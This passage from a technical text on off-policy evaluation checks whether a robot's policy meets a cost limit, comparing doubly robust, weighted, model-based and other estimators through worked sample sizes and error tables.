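The evaluator knows the behaviour policy's cost from the log and can check whether the model predicts it. The robot's model without speed passes this check exactly, because it predicts the overall stop rate in the log. Any regression that includes a constant passes on its own training data, because its residuals average zero there.

Failing the check is more informative. It can expose mistakes in the discounting or in how the simulation ends episodes, as well as errors that compound over a long episode. The earlier model of the permanently faulty machine would fail, because it predicts a cost of 63.4 over 100 steps when every logged episode has a cost of 100. But even a model that passes on new data has been tested only on the behaviour policy's mix of states and actions.

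### Satisfied, violated or undecided

The evaluator can now give one of three verdicts:

- **Satisfied**, if the upper bound on the cost is below the limit.
- **Violated**, if the lower bound is above the limit.
- **Undecided**, if the limit lies between the two bounds.

With 1,000 crossings and a margin of two standard errors, the robot's doubly robust bounds are about 0.067 and 0.153, so the verdict at a limit of 0.10 is undecided. The policy would falsely pass in about 2% of such logs, compared with 33% without the margin. With 50 crossings, the same rule would falsely pass the policy in about 36% of logs, those with no fast stop. The rule is therefore not safe without the event count and the exact limits.

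Telling a cost of 0.11 from a limit of 0.10 requires much more data than detecting the wrong model:

$$n=\frac{4\times0.466}{0.01^2}\approx18{,}600$$

Even a perfect cost model would lower this only to about 16,200. The evaluator can therefore expect most logs of between 360 and 18,600 crossings to show that the model is wrong, but not whether the policy meets the limit.

Other policies are much easier to judge. The table gives the log size at which the true cost is two standard errors from the limit, using the doubly robust estimator and the model without speed.

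| Share of crossings the policy takes fast | True cost | Correct verdict | Crossings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.056 | satisfied | 180 |
| 30% | 0.074 | satisfied | 1,050 |
| 40% | 0.092 | satisfied | 18,900 |
| 50% | 0.110 | violated | 18,600 |
| 100% | 0.200 | violated | 730 |

The first and last rows are optimistic, since 180 crossings contain fewer than four fast stops on average and 730 contain about 15.

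If the verdict is undecided, engineers could first approve the more cautious policy, which goes fast at 30% of crossings, and then use its log to evaluate the policy that goes fast at 50%. Fast crossings would be three times as common in the new log, so about 6,300 crossings would be enough instead of 18,600. The robot would stay within its limit while collecting this log.

### Which estimator suits which situation

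Most published comparisons rank estimators by squared error. Voloshin and colleagues (2019) recommended fitted Q evaluation when the system is random and the target policy differs greatly from the behaviour policy, and step-wise weighted importance sampling when episodes are short and the policies are similar. Doubly robust methods could do worse than models alone when data were limited, the policies differed greatly, or the logging probabilities were poorly estimated. Differences between the policies could also matter more than episode length. In one pair of tests, longer episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate.

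The economics survey's newer comparison confirms that squared error is a poor guide for a constraint. It simulates a programme of family visits and scores seven estimators on the same logs. With 500 trajectories of 16 steps, the results over 500 repetitions were:

| | Bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based, correct model | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Model-based, wrong model | +0.38 | 0.41 |
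| Doubly robust, correct model | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust, wrong model | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust, correct model, wrong logging probabilities | +0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | +1.71 | 7.86 |

The wrong model has about half the error of the doubly robust estimator, but most of that error is bias. The simulation measures reward, so a positive bias makes the policy look better than it is, just as underestimating a cost would. The doubly robust estimator avoids this bias, but its standard error is so large that a constraint check would often be inconclusive.

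Episode length changes the ranking among methods that use weights. With 64 steps and a correct model, the error was 124% of the true value for the ordinary doubly robust estimator, 21% for the weighted one and 13% for importance sampling with an occupancy ratio. The model-based estimate was off by only 3%, but its table could represent the simulated system exactly.

Choosing the best of several policies is a different task from checking one against a limit. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark for one-step decisions, found that choosing by model-based estimates identified the best policy more often than choosing by importance sampling, by about 2 to 10 percentage points. With seven candidates, however, choosing by importance sampling lost slightly less value on average.

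For a constraint check, the following choices give more importance to detecting model bias than to minimising squared error.

| Situation | Suitable estimator | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Short episodes, known logging probabilities, doubtful model | Doubly robust | Wide interval; few heavily weighted costs |
| The same, with a few very large weights | Weighted doubly robust | One trajectory has much of the weight; raw weights average far from 1 |
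| Model doubtful only in the first few steps | MAGIC | Nearly all the blending weight is on the model |
| Long episodes, state includes all relevant history | Double reinforcement learning | Estimate changes when the state includes more of the past |
| Long episodes, relevant history missing from the state | Doubly robust with full cumulative weights, if the effective sample allows | Effective sample size close to 1 |
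| Unknown logging probabilities | Doubly robust with estimated probabilities | Weights average far from 1, but a hidden influence may leave no sign |
| Target policy always takes one action per state, few matching trajectories | Model-based, with a pessimistic margin | Model error may leave no sign |
| Rare costs | Doubly robust, or exact limits if there are few events | No costs among the heavily weighted records |
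| Frequent or smooth costs, trusted model | Doubly robust, which a good model makes precise | Gap from the model-based estimate exceeds two standard errors |

Hanna and colleagues recommend the model-based bootstrap when the target policy is deterministic, and say it may be the only option when the logging probabilities are unknown. In both cases, there is little or no way to check the model for bias from the log, so the verdict should remain undecided unless other evidence, such as randomised decisions or trials of the target policy, supports the model.
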